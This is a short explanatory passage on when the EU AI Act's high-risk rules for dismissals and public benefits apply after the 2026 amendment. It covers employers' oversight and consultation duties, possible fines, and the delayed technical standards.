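The AI Act's high-risk rules for dismissals and public benefits apply from 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, the month given in the June 2026 interview with the two employment lawyers, but the European Union amended the Act on 8 July 2026. The changes took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 22 of the GDPR already applies.

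From December 2027, an employer that uses a high-risk system will have to ensure human oversight and inform workers' representatives before introducing the system. At the Göttingen conference that Buschmann and Klee describe, the labour judge Olaf Möllenkamp warned that an employer that fails to involve the representatives could be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, even for a first breach.

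Developers will have to show that their systems are accurate and work as intended, but the technical standards that should explain how to do this are late. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published one of them, on quality management. According to the European Parliament, the rest were still in development.
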